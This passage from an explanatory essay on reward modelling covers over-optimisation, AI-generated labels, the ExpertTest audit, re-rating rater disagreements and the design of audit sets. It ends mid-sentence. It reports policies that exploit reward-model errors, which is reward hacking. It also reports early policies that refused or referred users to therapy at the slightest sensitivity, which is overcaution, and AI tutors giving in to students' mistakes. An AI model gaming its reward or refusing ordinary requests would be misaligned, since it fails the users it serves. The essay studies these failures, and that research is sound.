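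Asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive, so Bai and colleagues used a second preference model as a check instead. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. The scores diverged less when the preference models were larger.

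The divergence between the two models reveals errors that depend on which comparisons each model learned from, but not judgments missing from both halves of the data. The same raters produced both halves under the same instructions, so the halves probably lack many of the same judgments. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may fail in correlated ways.

Their project also produced policies that had lost a context-dependent judgment. Early on, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Some users do need that advice, but a policy that follows such a simple rule doesn't distinguish them from users who are merely annoyed.

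Bai and colleagues trace the problem to how they collected their data. Because crowdworkers in the harmlessness task had picked the more harmful response, the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a difficult message looks like. A bland refusal or referral was enough for a very high harmlessness score, while helpfulness was harder to learn, so the policies over-optimised harmlessness and neglected helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, and the researchers proposed asking raters to choose the best available response in future.

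Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed this curve:

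gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected replies have moved from the policy's original ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises until d reaches α/2β, then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to experiments with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks and less over-optimisation. Penalising movement away from the starting policy worked much like stopping training early, and did not improve the best gold score for a given distance.

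These conditions were more favourable than real rating, because the gold model's ratings were consistent, represented no minority view and used only the text. Even so, policies optimised against the smaller models got worse. Random scoring errors alone don't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of true quality and follow a normal distribution, selecting for a higher score always raises expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. For quality to fall, the errors must be more extreme than a normal distribution would produce, or related to the kinds of reply that optimisation favours. A reward model that hasn't learned an exception makes the second kind of error, because it overrates every reply that violates the exception.

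### The state of the problem in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that over-optimisation still occurs in RLHF, best-of-n selection and DPO. With DPO, it can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models, each used to pick the best of up to 405 replies. Of the three, the standard Bradley-Terry model gave its own picks the highest scores, but a separate reward model standing in for human raters scored those picks lowest.

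However, the rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model can be wrong about every score and still be harmless, for instance if it adds the same amount to each. Its errors matter if they favour replies that optimisation can find. Strong reward models can also withstand a lot of selection on tasks with checkable answers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested eight reward models on five such tasks, and performance kept improving as the number of candidate answers grew, with one exception on one task. They did not test tact or other judgments without a right answer.

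*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit that compares rank by score with true usefulness among the highest-scoring candidates, then uses held-out data to decide how many candidates to sample. The audit would catch the bad reply in the three-reply example if whoever supplied the measure of usefulness recognised that reply as bad.

### Where the next labels come from

Labels from an AI judge or a reward model cost far less than labels from people. But if the labelling model records only which reply is better, a pair that splits raters 70/30 gets the same label as a pair they all agree on, and a reward model trained on those labels can't recover the 30%. Recording the predicted probabilities would preserve the split if the predictions were accurate, but it would not restore a judgment that the labelling model never learned.

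To build Skywork-Reward-V2, the model that did best on RewardBench 2, Liu and colleagues first had people verify a small set of comparisons. AI judges then labelled more, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts, until the team had about a million pairs. The next stage drew on tens of millions of pairs from public datasets and involved no human labelling. A pair went into the training set without further checks if its existing label agreed with the current reward model. If the two disagreed, AI judges decided. A label that repeated one of the model's errors could therefore go unchecked, while a label that corrected the error needed the judges' approval. The final training set contained 26 million pairs.

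Their experiments on the first stage suggest that the human contribution was hard to replace. Cleaning new data with AI judges alone improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human cleaning improved it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines for each comparison, a search engine and AI tools for jobs such as running code improved it by 3.2. Much of the advantage seems to have come from information the annotators looked up, which an ordinary rater on the kidney question might not have had.

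Yet the finished model is also good evidence for AI feedback. It predicted 77% of the human votes from Chatbot Arena, compared with about 64% for the best earlier open reward model. Those votes came from ordinary visitors, so agreement among AI judges can't explain the gain. An experimental version that also trained on discarded pairs with their labels flipped reached 80%. Flipping may have worked better here than in Yeh and Li's benchmark because most of the original second-stage labels had not come from people, and because a reward model trained on carefully verified human judgments was used to help choose which pairs to discard.

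Other studies also suggest that AI labels can be better on average. In the AlpacaFarm simulations, labels from one consistent GPT-4 prompt produced a better policy than deliberately noisy labels. In another study, a model trained with an AI judge that used rubrics drawn from published papers wrote research plans that experts preferred. The gain is likely to be largest where the raters' disagreements were mistakes.

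Developers can also keep collecting new human ratings. Bai and colleagues retrained their preference models and policies roughly every week on new comparisons of the latest policies' responses. To test whether fresh data mattered, they trained two policies on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each, one set entirely from early models and the other split evenly among early, intermediate and recent ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. New ratings can correct a reward model where the policy has begun to exploit it, although the 2026 survey reports that the gains shrink with each round.

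Even then, raters can only choose between the replies they see. If training against a reward model runs to completion with a penalty of strength λ, each reply's probability is proportional to:

original probability × exp(score / λ)

Raters split 70 to 30 in favour of reply B over reply C to the back-pain prompt. If the policy starts out giving each equally often, then with λ at 1 it ends up giving C 30% of the time, in line with the raters' preferences. With λ at 0.2, it gives C 1.4% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, at which C would almost vanish, though in practice developers stop training well before it reaches this limit.

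Bai and colleagues worried that this narrowing would make the new comparisons they collected less varied. They addressed this partly by deploying policies from different stages and rounds of training at the same time, so that raters still had different replies to choose from.

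## Testing whether raters know something the model does not

A rater who is right less often than a reward model may still have something to add. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows that an expert can make worse predictions than a model and still hold information that the model lacks. It introduces ExpertTest, a statistical test to detect such information.

In their example, an outcome Y is the sum of two quantities and some random noise:

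Y = X + U + noise

The model is given only X, so its best prediction is X. The expert sees both X and U, but she counts each only as +1 if positive or −1 if negative, and adds some noise of her own. In simulations, the model's average squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Rescaling her predictions optimally lowered her error only to 1.92. She is less accurate than the model, but her predictions contain information about U that no model could get from X, however much data it had. A rater who clicks the links in a reply has this kind of advantage over a reward model.

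### How ExpertTest works

The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the expert's judgment and the outcome are independent given the model's inputs. In other words, among cases with the same X, the expert's judgment is no guide to the outcome. The test works as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases with identical or nearly identical inputs.
2. Count the expert's mistakes across all the pairs, or calculate some other measure of loss.
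3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgments, so that each case gets the judgment she gave the other. Count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the previous step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Calculate the share of these shuffled datasets that contain fewer mistakes than the real one, breaking ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

If the expert used only X, she had no basis for treating two cases with the same X differently, so swapping her judgments on them should not make them less accurate on average. If her real judgments are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled ones, she was telling apart cases that look the same to the model. A p-value of 0.01 means that an expert with no extra information would do at least this well about once in a hundred tries.

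In the example with X and U, the researchers ran the test on 100 pairs drawn from 1,000 cases, and it detected the expert's extra information in 94% of simulations. When they also matched the pairs on U, which removed her advantage, the test gave a false alarm in 3%.

The test becomes unreliable if the paired cases differ too much. In another simulation, the researchers described 500 cases by three features and gave the expert no extra information. When they forced every case into a pair, the test gave a false positive every time.

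Much like the C term in the lens model equation, ExpertTest is used to detect valid judgment that a formula leaves out, but it doesn't require the formula to be a weighted sum.

### Doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals. Doctors had to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, combines nine facts about the patient, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin level. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted with bleeding in that time.

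By this standard, the doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught nearly as many of the serious cases (98%, compared with 99% for the doctors). A hospital that compared only these figures might use the score instead of doctors' judgment to decide whom to admit.

The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the decisions made no difference in most pairs, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. In 42 of the 44 pairs where it mattered, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other home. In the other two, they had done the reverse. If the doctors had known only the nine facts, the probability of a split at least this lopsided in their favour would have been about one in 18 billion.

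So the doctors were using something that the score's inputs don't include. They may have asked whether the patient takes blood thinners, for example, but the test can't identify what they knew. Admission itself could also explain part of the result, because it may lead to a procedure that the patient would have managed without at home. That would make the doctor's decision look better informed than it was. At these hospitals a specialist usually decided whether to do the procedure, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

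*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts ExpertTest to check whether college advisers' actions predict students' later outcomes in ways that administrative records can't explain.

### Missing information and ignored information

The bleeding patients matched on every input to the score, so the doctors' advantage had to come from information the score did not include. In other cases, the model has the necessary information but fails to use it.

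Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found an example in chest X-rays. They compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 X-rays, and the two groups did about equally well overall. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for the same 148 X-rays (29.6%), so their results could not show which of those patients had a collapsed lung. The radiologists could tell to some extent. One of them correctly cleared 43% of the patients in this group without a collapsed lung, while wrongly clearing 16% of those with one.

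The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they were using information in the image that the algorithms had not used. Overruling the algorithms would still not have improved accuracy much. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The radiologist who cleared 43% corrected 18 of the algorithms' mistakes and made 17 new ones. Another corrected 20 and made 29. The reference standard was a majority vote of five other radiologists, so habits that radiologists share may have made the three look better informed than they were.

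The same paper has an example in which the algorithm had less information than the people did. Volunteers looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The most accurate of four sets of volunteers was right 67% of the time. An algorithm that received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it, was right 72% of the time. But among photographs that the algorithm rated about equally, the volunteers' guesses helped predict which groups had succeeded. The volunteers may have used details that the 33 features left out.

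When a reward model loses a judgment because it ignores information in its input, a developer can address the loss with better training or a larger model. When the input lacks the information, the developer has to add it or keep asking people who have it.

### Adapting the test to a reward model

Alur and colleagues' test could be adapted to reward models, though they did not try this. One rater's label would replace the expert's judgment, and the developer must have kept that label out of the reward model's training data. An independent verdict would replace the outcome. An expert, or a group that has discussed the comparison, would give this verdict without knowing what the rater or the model chose.

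The input is harder to adapt, because two comparisons almost never contain the same text. The researchers warn that their pairing method doesn't scale well to inputs with many dimensions. A developer could instead pair comparisons by the gap between the reward model's two scores. The researchers did something similar in the bleeding study, where they also tested patients paired by risk score alone. Among 1,000 pairs, 36 swaps increased the doctors' mistakes and three reduced them.

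Suppose a reward model compares two replies to a user with a kidney condition, and scores the one that recommends ibuprofen 0.85 points above the one that warns against it. In another comparison, about back pain in a healthy user, the gap is also 0.85. A rater disagrees with the model on the kidney question and agrees with it on back pain. A pharmacist who has seen neither the scores nor the labels does the same. If the rater had instead agreed with the model on the kidney question and disagreed on back pain, both verdicts would have been wrong, so this pair is a small piece of evidence that the rater knew something the score gap doesn't reflect.

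Now suppose the developer has 40 such pairs, with these results:

| Pharmacist's verdict | Rater's labels | Pairs | Rater's mistakes | Model's mistakes | Effect of swapping one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right on both | Agrees with model on both | 22 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Model right on both | Dissents on one | 10 | 10 | 0 | None |
| Model wrong on one | Dissents on that one | 7 | 0 | 7 | Two more mistakes |
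| Model wrong on one | Dissents on the other one | 1 | 2 | 1 | Two fewer mistakes |

The model was right on 72 of the 80 comparisons (90%) and the rater on 68 (85%). Only eight pairs count towards the test, and seven of them favour the rater. Coin tosses would produce at least seven out of eight about 3.5% of the time, so this is moderately good evidence that the rater has information the model lacks. The pharmacist overruled the model in 7 of the 18 comparisons where the rater disagreed with it, but in only 1 of the 62 where the rater agreed.

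With enough data, though, almost any real reward model would probably fail this test. If a rater's mistakes are even partly independent of the model's, the rater's label will help predict where the model is wrong. Failing therefore doesn't show that the model has lost a particular exception or a minority judgment. Comparing results across different kinds of prompt would be more useful, since the labels should improve predictions most for the kinds where the model has lost more of the raters' judgments.

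Pairing by score gap also can't show whether the model lacked information or failed to use it, because the gap only summarizes what the model did with the text. To find out, the developer could first show the expert only the text that the model received. If the expert reaches the rater's verdict from that text, the model had the information and didn't use it. If the expert reaches it only after clicking the links or learning the user's age, the model lacked the information.

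*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that giving reward models more information may not be enough for them to predict raters' choices. People compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with personal facts about them and one without. On 291 comparisons with a clear preference, existing reward models predicted the person's choice only 59% of the time on average, even when given those facts. An AI judge with the facts scored 60%. A small model trained on other participants' choices, using 12 features of the replies, scored 73%. The existing reward models therefore fell short in large part because they had not learned when people want a reply to mention their personal details.

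### When the extra information would change the verdict

A rater's label can improve predictions without changing which reply ranks higher. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) make this criticism of audits like ExpertTest in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. Shah et al. measure the value of a person's judgment by the expected gain from taking it into account instead of keeping the model's decision. The value is zero if no judgment the person might give would change the best decision.

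One study compared a neural network with five radiologists on chest X-rays and looked at the 10% of cases where the model and radiologist disagreed most. When false alarms and missed diagnoses counted as equally bad, considering the radiologist's reading did not change the best decision in an estimated 11% of these cases. With the same readings and the same model, that share rose to 97% when a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed diagnosis.

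The point applies to the estimates from the summarisation data, where a rater was right 80.5% of the time and the reward model 84%. If their errors are independent, the model is wrong on 4% of the comparisons where the rater agrees with it and 44% of those where the rater disagrees. The model is ten times as likely to be wrong when the rater disagrees, but its choice is still more likely to be right than the rater's. If the developer only has to pick a winner and all mistakes are equally bad, a single disagreement has no value on Shah and colleagues' measure.

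A rater's dissent is more valuable if some mistakes are worse than others. The developer should side with the rater whenever wrongly keeping the model's choice would do more than about 1.3 times as much harm as wrongly overruling it, which is surely true of the kidney question. A dissent is also valuable if the developer can get more opinions before deciding.

### Asking three more raters

Suppose the developer sends every disagreement between rater and model to three fresh raters, who see the two replies but not the earlier verdicts. Out of 100 comparisons, the original rater is right and the model wrong on 12.9, and the model is right and the rater wrong on 16.4. If the original rater is right, all three fresh raters will take the same side with probability 0.805³, or 52%. If the original rater is wrong, all three will repeat the mistake with probability 0.195³, or 0.7%. When all three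 side with the dissenter, the dissenter is therefore right with probability:

(12.9 × 0.52) / (12.9 × 0.52 + 16.4 × 0.007) = 0.98

Repeating the calculation for each possible vote gives:

| Fresh raters who side with the dissenter | Share of disagreements | Chance that the dissenter is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 98% |
| 2 | 22% | 76% |
| 1 | 25% | 16% |
| 0 | 30% | 1% |

If a developer overrules the model only when all three fresh raters side with the dissenter, 23% of the disputed verdicts change, and nearly all of those changes are correct. But this rule recovers only about half of the dissenter's correct judgments. Requiring just two of the three votes recovers 90% of them, and the dissenter is right in 88% of the cases where the model is overruled. Getting three fresh ratings for every disagreement adds 88 ratings per 100 comparisons. Under the unanimity rule, the developer can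 stop as soon as one fresh rater sides with the model, which cuts the number to about 52.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. In some comparisons, a widespread misconception might mean that only 30% of raters are right, while the reward model is right 70% of the time because of its pretraining. If all three fresh raters side with the dissenter here, the dissenter has only a 1% chance of being right. The vote that strongly supported the dissenter under independence is now strong evidence that the raters share the misconception.

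Showing the fresh raters the model's verdict would introduce another shared influence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Some re-rating studies do show raters the model's verdict. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people judged disputes between a dataset's labels and two AI models after seeing the original label and both models' reasons. If the two people still disagreed, a vote decided, and the models had two of the five votes. An adjudicator who sided with the models may have been persuaded by them instead of reaching the same conclusion independently.

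*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for checking disputed benchmark labels. Adjudicators could use reference works, calculators and their own code, but not AI assistants. The paper also used an AI model as an extra rater, but warns that the model's agreement with a person is not evidence that the model is independent of the AI judges being tested.

Re-rating disagreements also misses mistakes that the rater and the model share. These make up 3% of all comparisons in the figures that assume independent errors, but the share may be higher in practice. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two AI judges to check whether AI tutors gave in to students' mistaken beliefs. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and a random 100 on which they agreed. They overturned the judges' shared verdict in 10 of those 100 cases, which they would have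 missed by reviewing only the disagreements.

### Asking the same rater twice

The developer can also ask the dissenter to judge the same comparison again later. If every mistake is a momentary slip, a repeated dissent is as informative as a second rater's agreement, and raises the chance that the dissenter is right from 44% to 76%. If the mistakes come from a lasting misconception, the rater will repeat them, and the chance stays at 44%. Asking twice therefore filters out slips, but it can't show that a settled judgment is correct.

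Asking the dissenter again also avoids a weakness of asking other people, who may not share the dissenter's values or knowledge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, only the person whose memories a reply used could say whether they wanted those memories mentioned. Ten participants judged 75 of their own comparisons again after three days, and chose the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. These rates are slightly harsh, since participants could also answer "about the same", which apparently counted as not repeating their choice. With so few comparisons, the rates are also uncertain by several points. Still, the trained model's 73% accuracy on strong preferences looks much better next to the 74% rate, because it predicted people's choices about as well as their own earlier choices did.

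Raters are inconsistent on simpler tasks too. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, using texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, then label them again two weeks later. The crowdworkers gave the same label as before 74% of the time and the same label as each other 67% of the time. If all their disagreements had come from slips, the two rates would have been equal. The seven-point difference suggests that they also had lasting differences of opinion, though some may have remembered their earlier answers. The difference was largest (14 points) for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and only six points for judging whether a text was offensive, which most people would expect to be the more subjective task.

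Abercrombie and colleagues also searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Many had repeated the items within the same session, when people could easily remember their answers. Two studies that varied the delay found that consistency fell as the delay grew. A developer should also swap the two replies between repeats, so that a rater who always clicks on the left doesn't look consistent. Developers can't use background information instead of repeats, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in their consistency.

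Asking the same rater again and asking fresh raters narrows down the explanation for a dissent. If the rater abandons the dissent and the fresh raters reject it, it was probably a slip. If the rater repeats it and the fresh raters agree, the model has probably missed something that most raters can see, unless they all share a misconception. If the rater repeats it and the fresh raters reject it, it may reflect a minority judgment, private information or a stubborn mistake, and telling these apart requires the rater's reasons or an expert.

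Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for whole items, in which disagreement between raters who are each consistent with themselves is a sign of real differences in perspective. Their experiment didn't confirm this. They had two specialists label the disputed texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these labels were not clearly related to the patterns of consistency. But the specialists hardly agreed with each other on two of the four tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence against the scheme.

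The second round is more informative if raters give their reasons in the first. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected the language-inference data that Chew and colleagues later analysed. On review, its four annotators stood by 89% of the 1,933 explanations they had written for their labels, while 83% of the explanations had the support of a majority of the other annotators. At least 111 explanations therefore had the support of the annotator who wrote them but not of a majority of the others.

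Peers can also accept explanations that are wrong. One text said that the price of a newspaper insert "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and annotators had to judge whether this contradicted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator said it did and explained why. Two of the three others accepted the explanation, so a vote among them would have kept it, but the first annotator reread it and withdrew it. The withdrawal was correct, because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum.

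### What more ratings can't settle

ExpertTest needs a trustworthy outcome, and nobody can supply one for a question such as whether a chatbot should suggest paracetamol or leave advice about medicines to a professional. An expert's answer to that question is also an opinion, so a rater who predicts it well may only share the expert's taste.

A verdict from the ordinary rater pool can even make a shared bias look like knowledge. Suppose a developer has removed a reward model's preference for long answers, but the raters still have it. A rater who favours length will then predict a panel's verdict better than the score gap does, and the rater will appear to know something the model does not. The rater does predict the verdict better, but only because of a bias that the developer removed from the model on purpose.

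Re-rating can also outvote a minority a second time. If 30% of raters hold a view, three fresh raters drawn at random will all share it only 2.7% of the time, and at least two will share it 22% of the time. For a view that 10% hold, the figures are 0.1% and 2.8%. The second vote would then appear to the developer to confirm that the dissenter was wrong. In the VariErr data, Chew and colleagues found that some pairs of annotators consistently accepted each other's interpretations, while other pairs consistently diverged. Whether a dissent is upheld may therefore depend on who reviews it. Sending it to people with relevant knowledge or a background similar to the dissenter's would help, if the developer knows who they are.

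Searching many categories for lost judgments also produces false alarms. A developer who runs ExpertTest on 50 kinds of prompt, with a threshold of 5% for each, should expect two or three rejections even if no rater has extra information. Dividing the threshold by 50, to 0.1%, keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. But the developer then needs ten informative pairs for each kind of prompt, even if all of them favour the rater, because the chance of ten coin flips all landing heads is 1 in 1,024. About 44 pairs in 1,000 were informative in the bleeding study. At that rate, ten informative pairs would take roughly 230 matched pairs, or 460 expert verdicts, and a rare exception may not occur that often in the whole dataset.

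## Designing audits that find missing judgments

Developers usually test a reward model on a random sample of comparisons, which is a slow way to find rare judgments. If a kind of case makes up a fraction f of all comparisons, a random sample of n comparisons misses it entirely with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

If a type of case occurs once in a thousand comparisons, a developer needs about 3,000 comparisons for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. One example is too few to estimate reliably how often the model gets such cases right, and a 95% chance of seeing at least ten requires about 15,700 comparisons.

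Someone also has to recognise the example as an exception, which is hard because a correct rating that breaks the usual rule looks much like a careless one.

The alternative is an audit set, comparisons that the developer chooses and labels with extra care to test the reward model rather than train it. The main difficulty is knowing which comparisons to include.

### Cases from people who know the exceptions

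The most direct method is to ask specialists for cases in which the usual answer is wrong. A pharmacist could write 50 questions in which the usual painkiller doesn't suit the user. If such questions make up one comparison in a thousand, the developer would need a random sample of about 50,000 comparisons to find that many.

For each case, the specialist writes a prompt and two replies, picks the better reply and records the fact that decides it. A second specialist judges the replies without seeing that verdict, and the developer keeps the cases on which the two agree. The reward model then scores the replies, which gives a failure rate for each kind of case and a list of failures to read. A model that passes all of 60 cases could still fail on up to 3/60, or 5%, of cases like them, by the same arithmetic as before.

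In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI judges of prompt safety on two specialist sets of prompts. One set has 194 English prompts built around slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of the judges' training data. The other has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which require local knowledge. Professional safety annotators labelled both sets.

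A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score, which reflects both missed unsafe prompts and false alarms, by an average of 0.06 on the English set. It didn't consistently help on the multilingual set, probably because most judges could already interpret the local terms. So the people who write an audit set can misjudge what information a model lacks. Some judges also did fairly well on the English set without the explanations, perhaps by using other clues in the prompt.

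Audits should report results separately for each kind of judgment they test. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that most open-weight and specialist reward models scored only slightly above chance on ContextualJudgeBench, where the better reply depends on supplied documents. Many of the models gave shorter replies higher scores, so they did well on tests of concision and badly on tests of completeness. They also often scored an attempted answer above an admission that the documents didn't contain enough information.

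Specialists can only write the exceptions they think of. A pharmacist may think of ibuprofen, while someone on dialysis may think of the advice to "drink plenty of water", which can be dangerous for people who have to limit their fluids. So the developer should ask the people the advice affects as well as specialists.

### Changing one fact at a time

A minimal pair is two comparisons that differ in a single fact. For the back-pain question, one prompt mentions the kidney condition and the other doesn't, while replies A and B stay the same. If raters prefer the ibuprofen reply for a healthy user, the model's preference should reverse when the condition appears. The developer should count a pair as passed only if the model gets both comparisons right, so that a model that ignores the condition fails every pair.

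Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write the thousands of pairs in their tests of context. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for nutritional facts and the other for economics, and each of the two replies suits one context. When people judged 100 samples of each version of the dataset, they agreed with the intended answers at least 95% of the time.

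UltraRM, an existing reward model, chose correctly 88% of the time when the context stated what mattered and 77% of the time when the context only described the user's situation. With 77% accuracy, it could have judged both halves correctly in as few as 55% of the pairs. The researchers deliberately made the right choice easy to identify once the context was known, so scores on natural prompts could be lower.

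An instruction to prefer bad replies also had little effect on UltraRM. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, its choices matched the human vote 77% of the time without the instruction and 72% with it, when following the instruction should have pushed agreement well below 50%. UltraRM is an old model, but Alloula and colleagues report that recent AI judges are still unlikely to change their verdicts when a new safety policy conflicts with what they learned in training. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) found that information about a user's values or preferred style helped reward models predict that user's choices, but they still performed more than 25% below the best achievable level.

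A reversal is good evidence only if the model doesn't also reverse its preference after irrelevant changes. *DynaCF* (2026) tests this by rewriting the preferred reply to remove features such as formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, and measuring how far the score gap moves and how often the preference flips. Alloula and colleagues used a similar control, giving each judge an explanation that belonged to a different prompt, and found no notable drop in performance.

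The edits also need checking, since a rewrite that adds a warning may also make the reply longer or less fluent. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two AI models scored rewrites from 1 to 10 on whether they changed the intended feature and left the rest alone. A developer would want people to check at least a sample of the edits too, because both models may miss the same problems. Even with good edits, minimal pairs can test only facts that someone thought to vary.

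### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters' written reasons can reveal considerations that the audit's designers didn't think to test. After each choice, the rater writes a sentence about what decided it. The developer groups the sentences by the consideration they mention, then edits replies or prompts to add or remove that consideration. If raters keep mentioning kidney conditions but adding one doesn't change the model's preference, the developer has found a consideration missing from the model's judgments.

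Chua and colleagues collected short reasons for every judgment in their Malaysian study, including the reasons for accepting a reply that didn't win. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses more structured questions. In its mushroom-foraging task, people say which mushroom they prefer and which features matter to them. Someone who explains a choice by colour and shape also implies that weight doesn't matter, which the choice alone would not show.

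Some evidence suggests that raters' brief reasons are informative. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds features in preference data without reading raters' explanations, then compared those features with 5,000 explanations from the Community Alignment dataset. An AI judge found that 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature the method had identified in the corresponding pair of replies, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from those absent from the pair.

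The other 40% are a natural place to look for missing considerations, but many will be vague. People are also poor at describing their own reasoning, and a rater who prefers long replies may sincerely say that the reply was "more helpful". Auditors can therefore use the reasons to decide what to test, and the edited replies to check whether the model responds to it.

To limit the extra work, a developer could ask raters for reasons whenever they disagree with the reward model and in a random tenth of the cases where they agree. Including some agreements would keep raters from learning that a request for a reason means the model disagrees.

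### Looking for patterns in disagreements

When new raters or an expert side with a rater who disagreed with the model, the model has probably made a mistake. Developers can use slice-discovery methods to look for groups of such mistakes. These methods represent each comparison as a list of numbers, group comparisons with similar numbers, and rank the groups by error rate. A person then reads the comparisons in the worst groups and tries to identify what they have in common.

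Movva and colleagues' method produces written descriptions of the features:

1. Convert each reply into numbers that represent its meaning, and subtract one reply's numbers from the other's.
2. Train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the differences with 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
3. Have an AI model read five pairs in which a feature is strong and describe what separates the replies. Check the description on 300 other pairs.
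4. Estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a reply's chance of winning, allowing for length.

Across seven datasets, using these features to predict raters' choices gave about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Three outside researchers judged 41 of 47 predictive features helpful.

In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing the request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the requests were toxic. Researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46% on RewardBench 2's safety prompts, up from 9%, with no clear loss elsewhere. But reversing labels in bulk would also overrule any voters who had rightly objected to an overcautious refusal.

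The method also revealed that emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points in Community Alignment. Three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on their choices might penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

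Movva and colleagues analysed what raters prefer. To adapt their method to find what reward models miss, a developer could collect cases where a rater and the model disagree, have fresh raters judge them, and replace the original choice in step 4 with whether the fresh raters agreed with the original rater. Features that predict this agreement would point to judgments the model handles badly.

However, the method derives its features from the replies alone, because adding the prompt didn't help predict choices. It could find that replies recommending ibuprofen differ from those that don't, but not that the recommendation is wrong only for users with a kidney condition. Slice-discovery methods can use the prompt, but they need several similar mistakes to form a group, so an exception that occurs once in the dataset will not form one.

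### When several models agree

Developers can also inspect comparisons where the reward model's scores seem uncertain. To find them, they can train an ensemble, several copies of the model with different random starting points, and look for the comparisons on which the copies' scores vary most. This takes little extra work once the copies are trained, and it finds cases where the training data doesn't determine which response is better.

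Looking for disagreement among copies of a reward model can miss judgments that are consistently wrong in the training data, as can Bai and colleagues' check with a second preference model. All the copies will learn the usual rule and score the ibuprofen reply higher with high confidence.

Models from different companies also share many errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people with Claude Sonnet and Gemini on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. If an audit could pick the right answer whenever either model gave it, accuracy on held-out questions would be 75%. Replacing one of the models with people would raise this to 78% to 79%. A second AI model therefore helps, but less than a panel of people.

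Repeated checks by similar reviewers can create false confidence. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, and two reviewers approve it. The developer assumes that reviewers approve correct labels 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. Two approvals then raise the chance that the label is right to:

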